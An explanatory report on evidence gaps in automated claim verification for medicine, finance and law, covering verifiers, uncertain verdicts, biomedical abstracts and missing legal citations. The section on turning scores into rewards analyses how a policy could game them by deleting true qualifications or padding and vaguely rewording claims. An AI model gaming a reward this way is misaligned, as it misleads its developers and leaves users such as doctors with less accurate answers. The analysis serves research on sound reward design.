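# Evidence gaps in medicine, finance and law for automated claim verification

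## How claim verifiers work and what happens when evidence is missing

Automated claim verification uses software to check the factual statements in a text against documents. Much of the current work applies it to language models, whose fluent answers can mix true and false statements. The usual tool is a search-augmented verifier, which retrieves documents for a claim and has a language model judge the claim against them. Developers use these verifiers both to measure a model's accuracy and to train it. In training, the verdicts on an answer add up to a score that serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

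A claim is easiest to verify when the document that would settle it is free to read and easy to find, but in medicine, finance and law it is often neither. A trial report may be behind a journal's paywall, and a market figure may be in a database that only subscribers can open. A legal rule may hold in one country but not in another, or may have changed recently. An evidence gap occurs when evidence that would settle the claim exists but the verifier cannot reach it. The verifier must still return a verdict, and the designers of the score must decide how much credit to give it.

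### From an answer to a score

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written investment research, includes a report in which the model wrote that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. Elsewhere in the benchmark a model put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, another software company, at $35 billion. Suppose that one answer contains both statements, together with a figure for Amazon's market share that comes from a subscription database. (The market-share figure is an addition for the sake of the example.)

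The verifier first splits the answer into atomic claims, single factual statements that a checker can test separately. This answer might contain four: the CMA accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace; the CMA closed that investigation in February 2024; Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys was worth $35 billion; and the market-share figure. Each claim has to make sense alone, since "it closed the investigation" is useless as a search query. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore gives the extracting model up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it, so that the model can replace pronouns with names.

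How a verifier extracts claims affects the score, because a single error or gap in the evidence can count several times when claims overlap. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier verifier, turned one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

The verifier then searches for evidence. VeriScore sends the claim itself to Google and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. Other systems have a language model write the query and refine it over several rounds. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when to search, when to open a page and when to stop, with at most 30 tool calls per claim.

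A language model then reads the claim beside the retrieved text and returns one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the documents state or imply the claim. "Refuted" means they contain something incompatible with it. "Uncertain" covers all other cases, which papers variously call inconclusive, undecidable, unverifiable or not enough information. *FEVER* (2018), a dataset for fact-checking against Wikipedia, already used this three-way division. Its annotators chose the third label when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute a claim, so the label depended on Wikipedia's contents as well as on the claim. Some systems, such as OpenFC, add a fourth verdict for cases where credible sources conflict. Here, "uncertain" includes those cases.

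VeriScore labels a claim with several parts as supported only if every part has support and no search result contradicts any part. The claim is contradicted if at least one part has evidence against it and none for it. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence both ways. A claim with four supported parts and one that no search result mentions is therefore inconclusive, and professional claims tend to have many parts because they include dates, doses, exceptions and conditions.

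In the example, the CMA's case page dates both the commitments decision and the closure to 3 November, so the claim about commitments is supported and the claim about February is refuted. Other sources support the Ansys price. The link the model cited for it never existed, but a verifier that runs its own search does not need the link. No search result mentions the market share, so that claim is uncertain. The simplest score is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5.

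All this depends on the language model detecting when its documents are insufficient, which it often fails to do. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly deleted the sentences a verifier had cited for its verdict and had it check the claim again. A verifier that relied on its evidence would switch to "not enough information". Off-the-shelf models frequently kept their verdict, citing an unrelated sentence or none at all, which the researchers attribute partly to facts memorised in training. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often verifiers label an unsupported claim as supported. On one benchmark the rate was 89% for Qwen3-8B, a small model working without search, compared with 64% for SAFE and 55% for VeriScore, which do search.

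Verifiers also make the opposite mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on legal citations, reports that weaker models took a case's absence from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, as direct evidence that the case was made up. The share of claims found unsupported therefore depends partly on the verifier. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two verifiers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. The fact-checking model MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, while a general language model acting as judge flagged 11.0%. Finance had the highest rate under both, at 37.5% and 13.5%. The ranking of subject areas is probably more trustworthy than either verifier's percentages.

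### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The procedure goes back to three metrics for long answers, and all three count a claim without evidence against the model. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into atomic facts and computed the share supported by a chosen knowledge source, Wikipedia. Facts that Wikipedia omits and facts that it contradicts both count as "not supported". A model loses nothing by abstaining (saying that it does not know) or by writing fewer facts. The researchers examined 30 "not supported" facts from the search engine Perplexity and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven failed when the researchers read the whole page, often because it lacked a fact that it should have mentioned if true.

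SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE runs five searches per fact by default and can label a true fact unsupported because the search snippets do not show it. This happened with the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, which several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page confirm.

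VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice and fiction when it extracts claims, so that a model does not lose points for sentences that nobody could check. It labels each remaining claim "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive", but Song and colleagues merge the last two into "unsupported" for scoring because contradictions were so rare. Of 320 claims that their annotators checked by hand against search results, 176 were supported (55%), 9 were contradicted (2.8%) and 135 were inconclusive (42.2%), so the merged class held 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one.

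### What an uncertain verdict can hide

A claim with an uncertain verdict may be false, true but supported by evidence the verifier couldn't reach, or impossible to settle because it is too vague or leaves out what a checker would need to identify its subject. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims by hand, using full web pages and further searches. One claim, "Google Angular supports dependency injection", proved true. The snippets did not show that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of the page did. No evidence could settle two others, including a claim that an unnamed group of archaeologists had unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum on a hot afternoon. A popular science article weakly contradicted one more, and the other eleven remained unresolved.

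Those claims came from general-interest questions, and the researchers had only the open web. In medicine, finance and law, a person with the right subscription could presumably settle a larger share of claims. Such claims call for better access or for escalation, which means sending an uncertain claim to a more expensive check, such as reading the full text or asking a human expert. Neither remedy helps in the archaeologists' case.

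The verifier also needs a rule for when missing evidence refutes a claim. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) sets a strict one, under which absence justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact entity, period, attribute and collection in question. A complete list of a company's directors in 2025 refutes the claim that someone missing from it was a director that year, but not the same claim about 2019. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written from a model's memory, similarly instructs its verifier to mark a claim "refuted" only when a positive statement contradicts it. According to the paper, a naive judge without that rule overcounts false claims.

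Most professional sources are incomplete, so a citation missing from them may still be genuine. Coverage is the share of the relevant documents that a verifier's search tool or database contains. Suppose a verifier checks 200 legal citations, of which 190 are genuine and 10 are invented, against a case-law database with 90% coverage. The database will lack all 10 invented cases and 19 of the genuine ones, so a missing citation is nearly twice as likely to be genuine as invented.

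Evidence gaps in the three professions take a handful of forms:

- Paywall: the dose at which a side effect appeared is in the full text of a trial report, and the journal charges for access. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking the references in manuscripts, names full-text access as a barrier to its use and notes that open publication is far more established in computer science than in medicine.
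- Proprietary data: a claim compares a company's profit with analysts' average forecast, which a data vendor licenses to subscribers.
- Jurisdiction: a creditor generally has six years to sue over a simple contract debt in England and five in Scotland, and a search on a Scottish case returns English pages.
- Outdated page: a central bank changed its interest rate this morning, and the top search result gives yesterday's rate.
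- Weak substitute: the search finds a press release about a merger instead of the regulatory filing, and the press release omits the condition that the claim is about.

Paywalls and proprietary data tend to leave the verifier with no evidence, in which case "uncertain" is the right verdict. The English limitation period, yesterday's interest rate and the press release are riskier because they give the verifier a document on the right subject that can lead it to a confident but wrong verdict.

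### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of policy. For each prompt the policy writes several different answers. The verifier scores each answer, and the training algorithm compares the scores with one another. In the widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the result of the comparison is the answer's advantage. If the *n* answers to one prompt earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of answer *i* is

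*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*₁…*r*ₙ) / standard deviation of *r*₁…*r*ₙ

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean but skips the division. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Speed used to be an obstacle because a training run needs a very large number of verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

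This scheme only uses differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so an answer with a middling score gets a positive advantage if the others did worse. The algorithm has no information about why one answer scored below another, so a point lost because evidence is behind a paywall lowers the advantage exactly as much as a point lost for a false claim. This allows reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

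### Three ways to count an uncertain claim

The designer of a verifier can count uncertain claims as errors (a strict default), count them as correct (a lenient default), or exclude them from the score. With *S* supported, *R* refuted and *U* uncertain claims, the strict score is *S*/(*S*+*R*+*U*), the lenient score is (*S*+*U*)/(*S*+*R*+*U*), and the score with exclusion is *S*/(*S*+*R*). FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore use the strict default, and developers have trained models under both the strict and lenient defaults.

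For an answer with ten claims, a verifier might support six, refute one and find three uncertain. If it is right about the seven it decides, and two of the three uncertain claims are true, then eight of the ten claims are true and the true precision is 0.80. None of the rules gives that figure. The strict score is 0.60, which would be correct if all three uncertain claims were false. The lenient score is 0.90, which would be correct if all three were true. Excluding the uncertain claims gives 6/7, or about 0.86, which would be correct if uncertain claims were true as often as decided ones.

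The strict default makes more errors when the verifier fails to confirm more true claims, and a cautious verifier can miss most of them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a strict checker on whether numbers in papers by AI research agents can be traced to their sources. The checker certified only 34% of the traceable claims in the held-out test, and the paper warns against treating the rest as failures. A language model on the same task recognised 97% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 labelled claims that were not traceable.

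In training, a rule's effect on the policy's next answer matters more than its accuracy on the current one. The policy could delete the three uncertain claims, or it could keep them and add three more of the same kind.

| Rule | Original answer | Three uncertain claims deleted | Three uncertain claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict default | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| Lenient default | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
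| Exclusion | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Under the strict default, deleting the three claims that lack evidence raises the score. It also raises true precision from 0.80 to 0.86, because one of the three is false, but the other two are true, and in a medical or legal answer they may be the specialised details that prompted the question. Under the lenient default, adding three more claims that lack evidence raises the score. If the new claims are all false, true precision falls to 8/13, or 0.62, while the lenient score rises to 0.92. When claims that lack evidence are excluded from the score, neither edit changes it.

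Rewarding completeness does not necessarily discourage these deletions. VeriScore combines precision with a recall term, *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is a typical number of claims for the subject area. With *K* = 8, recall is 0.75 both before and after the deletion, and the combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

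*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a hallucination score, where lower is better. It gives an undecidable claim half the weight of an unsupported one and divides the total by the square root of the number of claims. The ten-claim answer scores 0.79. Deleting its undecidable claims lowers the score to 0.38 and adding more raises it to 1.11, so even at half weight, the score favours deletion.

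Suppose the policy sampled the three versions in the table as answers to one prompt. Under the strict default, their mean score is 0.64, and the original, shortened and padded answers deviate from it by −0.04, +0.22 and −0.18. Under the lenient default, the deviations are much smaller, at +0.01, −0.04 and +0.03, but GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are −0.24, +1.33 and −1.09 under the strict default, and +0.24, −1.33 and +1.09 under the lenient one. The two defaults therefore push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, even though the answers and evidence are the same. Under exclusion, all three advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

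Exclusion also has a weakness. If the policy rewords the refuted claim so vaguely that no document contradicts it, the claim becomes uncertain and drops out of the count, which raises the score from 6/7 to 6/6. The same rewording raises the lenient score from 9/10 to 10/10 but leaves the strict score at 6/10.

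## Biomedical claims checked against abstracts instead of full papers

When a biomedical paper is behind a paywall, its abstract is usually still free. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, displays abstracts for most of the papers it lists, and many automated verifiers read only those. *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) uses PubMed abstracts as evidence because they are dense with information and because publishers often restrict access to full articles.

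Researchers test such systems on datasets that have the same limit. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with abstracts that bear on them. *SciFact-Open* (2022) defines "not enough info" to mean only that the abstract neither supports nor refutes the claim, so the full paper may still contain the deciding figure.

### Escalating from the abstract to the paper

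*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks a claim against the abstract of the paper cited for it, and opens the full paper only if the abstract leaves the claim uncertain. A language model extracts the title and any identifiers from the reference, and the system looks these up in scholarly indexes until it finds a matching abstract. GPT-5.4 then uses the abstract to judge the claim "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain". If the verdict is "uncertain", the system searches for a free copy of the paper, cuts it into passages and picks up to two that are closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4 gives the final verdict from those passages, with the abstract as background.

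The researchers tested the retrieval steps on the 412 papers cited in SCitance, a dataset whose claims are sentences in which one scientific paper cites another. The system found abstracts for 391 papers (94.9%) and full text for 333 (80.8%). It found only the abstract for 74 papers (18.0%) and neither for 5 (1.2%). Of the full texts, 253 came from PubMed Central, the free archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a language model found the other 80 by searching the web. Without that web search, full-text coverage would have been 61%.

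Sadeghi and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 for the first step because of how it handled incomplete abstracts. They gave four models 565 SCitance claims, each with only its abstract. GPT-5.4 was cautious and labelled 33% of supported claims uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the other way and labelled 34% of uncertain claims supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash made both mistakes, labelling 29% of supported claims uncertain and recognising only 61% of uncertain claims. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most even, recognising 81% of supported claims, 86% of contradicted ones and 74% of uncertain ones.

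The rule for counting uncertain claims can offset GPT-5.4's kind of error but not Claude's. If an answer makes 100 claims and the cited abstracts support all of them, it would score 0.62 under the strict default and 0.95 under the lenient one at GPT-5.4's error rates. If the abstracts settle none of the claims, the strict score should be 0, but at Claude's error rates it would be 0.34. Neither default can correct this, because the verifier has already counted 34 claims as supported. In a two-step system, caution does little harm because an uncertain verdict only triggers a second check.

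On the 91 held-out test claims, DeepSciVerify reached a micro-F1 of 86.7 (here, the percentage of correct verdicts). The best result from abstracts alone was GPT-4's 82.2. The 4.5-point gain is about four claims, so the researchers advise caution. GPT-5.4 settled 61 claims from the abstract and got 57 right. It escalated the other 30 to GPT-4, which correctly resolved 13 and correctly left 9 as uncertain. GPT-4 wrongly left one as uncertain and gave a wrong verdict on the remaining 7.

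Full text helped less when a single model did both jobs. GPT-4 fell from 82.2 to 81.3, Claude rose from 81.1 to 82.4, and GPT-5.4 improved most, from 74.4 to 79.1. When a language model selected the relevant lines instead of the similarity search, the gain over GPT-4's abstract-only result shrank to 1.1 points. The researchers attribute this to passages that were on topic but weak as evidence, which led the system to mark uncertain claims as supported.

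### What the dataset's labels can show

SCitance derives from SciFact, and its labels record whether the abstract settles the claim. According to the labels, the abstracts already settled the 13 claims that escalation corrected, so the second step made up for GPT-5.4's caution and may not have found anything that the abstracts lacked. The 7 wrong verdicts may or may not be real errors, because SCitance labels a claim "uncertain" if only the full paper supports it, and a verifier that finds the support is marked wrong. To measure how often escalation finds evidence missing from abstracts, researchers would need labels from people who had read the full papers.

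SciFact's *Evidence annotation guide*, a working document for annotators, told them to "withhold scientific skepticism" and take the authors' words at face value, even if the methods looked flawed. Sentences about earlier research also counted as evidence, so an abstract that mentions previous findings that aspirin reduces headaches would fully support that claim.

Evidence for a special case also counted as full support for a general claim. In the guide's example, "smoking causes lung cancer in men" supports "smoking causes cancer". This is a fair reading of ordinary English, but the same rule could let a trial in adult men support a claim about how a drug works in patients generally. SCitance presumably inherits these conventions. If so, a high score on it is weak evidence that a verifier can handle subgroups or badly run studies.

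The dataset's contradicted claims are also artificial. GPT-3.5 generated them by negating real citation sentences, and a negated sentence is probably easier to catch than one that gives the wrong dose. With the uncertain claims removed, the four models scored between 86.5 and 93.2 using only abstracts.

### What abstracts leave out

An abstract has room for little beyond the main result. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, abstracts often omit details such as experimental conditions, quantitative results and limitations. In a drug trial, these could include the rarer harms, the number of participants who dropped out, and separate results for each dose and for patients over 75.

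*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that synthesises medical evidence. The researchers discarded conclusions that could not be reproduced from the data in the available texts, most often because the abstracts of the underlying studies left out the outcome or discussed it without clear statistics.

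One of the questions concerns a trial of Covid testing in schools. The trial compared ten days of self-isolation with continued attendance and daily testing for people who had been in contact with a case at school. Its headline result, the kind an abstract reports, appears to support the claim that infection rates were the same under both policies. The rate of symptomatic infections confirmed by laboratory (PCR) test was 0.96 times as high with daily testing as with isolation, and the trial found daily testing non-inferior. A verifier with only that result would probably return "supported".

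The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain. PCR data for staff were available for only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing, and the confidence intervals were wide. Even for symptomatic infections, the interval ran from 0.75 to 1.22, so the true effect could plausibly range from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. Polzak and colleagues add that the question was about all infections, while the headline figure excludes those without symptoms.

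DeepSciVerify would probably miss this problem. It checks the full paper only if GPT-5.4 flags the abstract as insufficient, which wouldn't happen if GPT-5.4 accepted the headline result. Even the full paper might not be enough, since it was openly available in this case and all 24 models that Polzak and colleagues tested still got the question wrong.

Training with an abstract-only verifier could teach a model to leave out such qualifications, because the strict default rewards it for deleting uncertain claims. An answer that makes only the claim about equal infection rates would score 1/1. If it added that PCR data for staff were missing at many schools and that the Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain, and the abstract mentioned neither point, it would score 1/3, even though the longer answer would be more useful to a doctor or head teacher. Developers already use verdicts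 on medical claims as rewards, so this could happen in practice.

Abstracts also tend to state findings more firmly than the rest of the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, thousands of full articles from eight journals. The model rated how strongly the main result was claimed in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusions, on a scale from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. In one of those six, *Healthcare* (2,955 articles), they were strongest in the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

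All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and all the ratings come from one model. That model was given the whole article when it rated each section, so the study does not directly test whether a model given only the abstract would be overconfident. The discussion is also not necessarily the most accurate section, since authors may hedge too much there.

### When full text improves the verdict

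Polzak and colleagues also tested models on the studies behind each Cochrane conclusion, once with full text wherever it was openly available and once with abstracts only. Each question asked how a treatment affected an outcome, and the possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The strongest models usually did better with full text, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, by as much as 24.8 points for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model.

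The researchers' explanation is that weaker models struggle with long inputs, since accuracy generally fell as the source texts grew longer. The HuatuoGPT figure may exaggerate the effect because that model could take in only about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the researchers split longer material into pieces. It also gave validly formatted answers to fewer than 60% of the questions.

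The benchmark probably understates how much full text helps strong models. Only 114 of the 329 source articles had open full text, so both runs used the same abstract for the other 215. The researchers had also removed the conclusions that the available texts could not support, and many of those are presumably the cases where a paywalled paper would have helped most.

Even with the full text, the models were not sceptical enough. All of them did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", often choosing "no difference" instead. The researchers also prompted models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence. Models still did worse on questions with weaker evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points from 62.4%, the highest of any model under the basic prompt.

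*Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) found that abstracts were good enough for a different task. Affinage uses language models to summarise what scientists know about the function of 19,293 human genes, and it reads only abstracts. To find out what this missed, the researchers repeated the work on 100 genes with full papers, of which they could obtain about 46%. On the 76 genes with usable summaries from both runs, the number of extracted findings rose from 925 to 1,075 (16.2%), but this took about 15 times as much reading. The full-text summaries were no better. A judge model preferred them 20 times and the abstract-only summaries 24 times, with 33 ties.

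This result probably does not carry over to claim verification. A summary of a gene's function can be good even if it omits a detail that appears only in a results section. But a verifier has to check whatever detail the claim contains, so it might need findings like the 150 additional ones.

### Finding the right abstract

DeepSciVerify starts from a reference, which identifies the paper to look for. Many claims in model-written answers come without one, so the verifier must first find a relevant paper. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saqlain, 2026) tested this step on 100 SciFact claims, using two small Gemini models and PubMed abstracts as the only searchable source. In the table, the "right paper" is one that SciFact's annotators used to settle the claim, and each range covers the results of the two models.

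| Set-up | Right paper found | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No search, answers from memory | n/a | 55–59% |
| One search with the claim as the query | 6% | 49–53% |
| Model writes its own queries | 19–20% | 62% |
| Right abstracts supplied | n/a | 79–86% |

The models wrote short queries, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", rather than whole sentences, and sometimes corrected a misspelling in the claim that would have made a literal search fail. With only 100 claims, the differences between the first three set-ups could be due to chance, but the gap between the third and the last is too large for that. Saqlain concludes that finding the right paper is a bigger obstacle than judging it.

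The search method also changed how often the models returned "uncertain". With the claim as the query, they returned it for 59% and 70% of claims, while the true share was 36%. When the models wrote their own queries, they gave definite verdicts too often and recognised only 33% and 42% of the uncertain claims. They also stopped early, averaging fewer than two of the four searches allowed. Saqlain notes that some of these apparent errors may be correct answers, because the labels refer to particular abstracts while the models searched all of PubMed.

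Without search, the models cited 335 PubMed identifiers from memory. Of these, 327 belonged to real papers, but a separate judge model rated only 3 as relevant to the claim. In one case, the citation for a claim about immune-system proteins led to an article on children's glasses. When the models could search, 67% of their citations were relevant. A verifier that only checks whether a reference exists would have passed nearly all the citations from memory.

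### How much of the biomedical literature is free to read

The share of papers that a verifier can open depends on which papers it needs and where it looks.

| Study | Papers needed | Full text obtained | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 412 papers cited in SCitance | 80.8% | PubMed Central and web search |
| Di Bernardo and Cheeseman | Papers cited for 100 genes | About 46% | PubMed Central, Europe PMC and Unpaywall |
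| Polzak and colleagues | 329 studies from Cochrane reviews | 34.7% | A collection of openly licensed articles |

The figure for the Cochrane studies is low partly because Polzak and colleagues used only articles licensed for redistribution. A verifier could read some of the excluded articles, even without permission to republish them. But Sadeghi and colleagues warn their search model that publishers' sites often block automated downloads even when a page opens in a browser.

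Access to new research has improved since the NIH changed its rules in 2025. Penn State Open Science's *New NIH Open Access Policy goes into effect July 1, 2025* (2025) explains that authors with NIH funding must now submit their manuscript to PubMed Central as soon as a journal accepts it, and that the manuscript becomes public on the day of publication. The previous policy, from 2008, allowed a delay of up to 12 months. It still made more than 1.5 million articles free, according to *NIH Accelerates Effective Implementation Date for Public Access Policy* (2025), a statement by the agency's director.

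Most NIH-funded papers were already due to become free within a year, so the new policy mainly opens the most recent ones sooner. Harvard Medical School's *What is the NIH Public Access Policy?* notes that the policy applies only to manuscripts accepted on or after 1 July 2025. It doesn't cover research without NIH funding, including many trials that drug companies pay for, so it doesn't help a verifier that needs a paywalled company trial from 2012.

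Other US agencies are moving in the same direction. In 2022 the White House science office told all federal research funders to end the 12-month delay. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research* (2026) found that seven of the nine agencies it reviewed had updated their plans or policies, while two were still drafting theirs. The 2022 guidance also calls for machine-readable formats, which would make papers easier for verifiers to process. The free copy is typically the accepted manuscript, which may be formatted differently from the journal's final version.

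The cost of open publication may limit how many full papers become free to read. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in the trade publication *Research & Development World* that many publishers still impose embargoes of six to twelve months, and that several large ones charge authors to lift them. Open publication of a single paper in *Nature* can cost nearly $13,000. GAO estimates that publishing charges for the agencies it examined came to $295 million in 2024 and could reach $1 billion a year. For older papers that remain behind a paywall, a verifier still needs a journal subscription, a licensed clinical reference or a human expert with access.

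## US court citations missing from free case-law databases

CourtListener, the main free database of US court opinions, fails to find about one in ten of the citations in genuine legal briefs. A verifier has to tell these apart from cases that a language model made up. The gap exists even though citations to court opinions should be among the easiest professional claims to verify, since the opinions are in the public domain and no publisher can restrict access to them as a journal can with a trial report.

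Made-up cases are now a regular problem for courts. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. The study also gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more obscure cases, which free databases are more likely to lack.

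### How the benchmark works

The LePhantomCite benchmark consists of 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The other 300 are language models' summaries of what a case decided. The researchers checked the summaries by hand against Westlaw, a subscription database, and found 42 to be accurate.

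A typical citation is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. (A reporter is a series of books that prints court opinions.) The number 767 is the pincite, the page that supports the lawyer's point, and the brackets give the court and year. Any of these parts can be wrong, and so can the lawyer's account of the opinion. The researchers introduced five kinds of error into the briefs:

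| Error | How the researchers made it | Number in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Random numbers with a made-up reporter, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 158 |
| Wrong case name | The name or the reporter reference of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong pincite | An earlier page of the same opinion | 177 |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 167 |
| Misrepresented ruling | A changed legal rule, such as a different burden of proof | 416 |

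The last figure includes the false summaries written by language models. The researchers applied the first two kinds of error to every mention of the case in a brief, so that a model could not detect them by comparing mentions.

They then tested models as agents with up to 30 steps per excerpt. The agent first enters the reporter reference into CourtListener's lookup tool. If that fails, it can search CourtListener by keyword and then the open web. Once it has an opinion, it searches the text for the quoted words. After each step, it updates a list that marks every citation, quotation and ruling as pending, correct or hallucinated.

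At the end, the agent submits only the items it considers hallucinated, so anything still pending passes, as it would under a lenient default. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of 3,396 claims about court decisions, keeps the third verdict. A quarter of its claims are labeled "Not Found", including plausible details that the decision never mentions, such as the length of a prison sentence.

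### The 132 citations that CourtListener could not find

The collected briefs cited 27,949 distinct references, and CourtListener's lookup failed on 2,854 of them (10.2%). Most of these used the numbering of Westlaw or its rival Lexis. The researchers left them all unaltered, and 132 ended up in the test set. They treated these as correct, so a model that flagged one as hallucinated was counted as wrong.

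| Model | Flagged, out of 132 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54 | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 14 | about 11% |

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources and left 33 open because the evidence was inconclusive. It never checked the rest, typically because they had unusual formats. (The paper gives 88 as the number GPT-5 did not flag, but 132 minus 33 is 99.) When GPT-5 reached a verdict on a missing citation, it was wrong in 33 of 73 cases.

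One of the 40 was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, a decision by a federal trial court in South Carolina. Westlaw assigns the "WL" number, and CourtListener's lookup returned nothing. GPT-5 searched the web and found a document from a Pennsylvania federal court that cited the same case under the same number. A Google Scholar search also found nothing, but GPT-5 correctly inferred that Google Scholar might not include an unpublished decision.

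Finding a citation repeated elsewhere is weaker evidence that a case exists than finding the opinion. Courts that punish lawyers for inventing cases often name those cases in their orders, so a web search can turn up a false citation in an official document. Even an opinion that appears in full in a trusted database can be fake. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the text of *Varghese*, one of the fake cases from *Mata*, and linked it to other fake cases, but removed the text within days.

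Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the fewest false alarms because it often searched for the opinion itself instead of its Westlaw number, which CourtListener may lack even when it has the case. But this approach doesn't check the number, which can be the part that is wrong. In one real filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

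An answer consisting of these 132 citations would have a true precision of 1. With GPT-5 as the verifier, its measured precision would be 0.30 (40/132) under the strict default and 0.75 (99/132) under the lenient default. With Gemini, even the lenient score would be only 0.34, because Gemini treated most of the missing citations as false.

Commercial tools have the same problem. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the journalist Bob Ambrogi tests a citation checker that relies on CourtListener by uploading one of his own briefs with a few fake citations added. The tool caught the fakes, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected a genuine case because his brief abbreviated "United States Department of Justice". Ambrogi didn't mind, since he would rather check a few citations by hand than miss a fake. That is sensible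 for a lawyer, who can look up each flagged case before filing, but nobody does this in training, so the false alarms directly affect the reward.

### Precision, recall and page numbers

The benchmark's main results cover all five kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contained an error, and recall is the share of errors that the model flagged.

| System | Precision | Recall |
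|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 25.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agent | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, no search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5, agent | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

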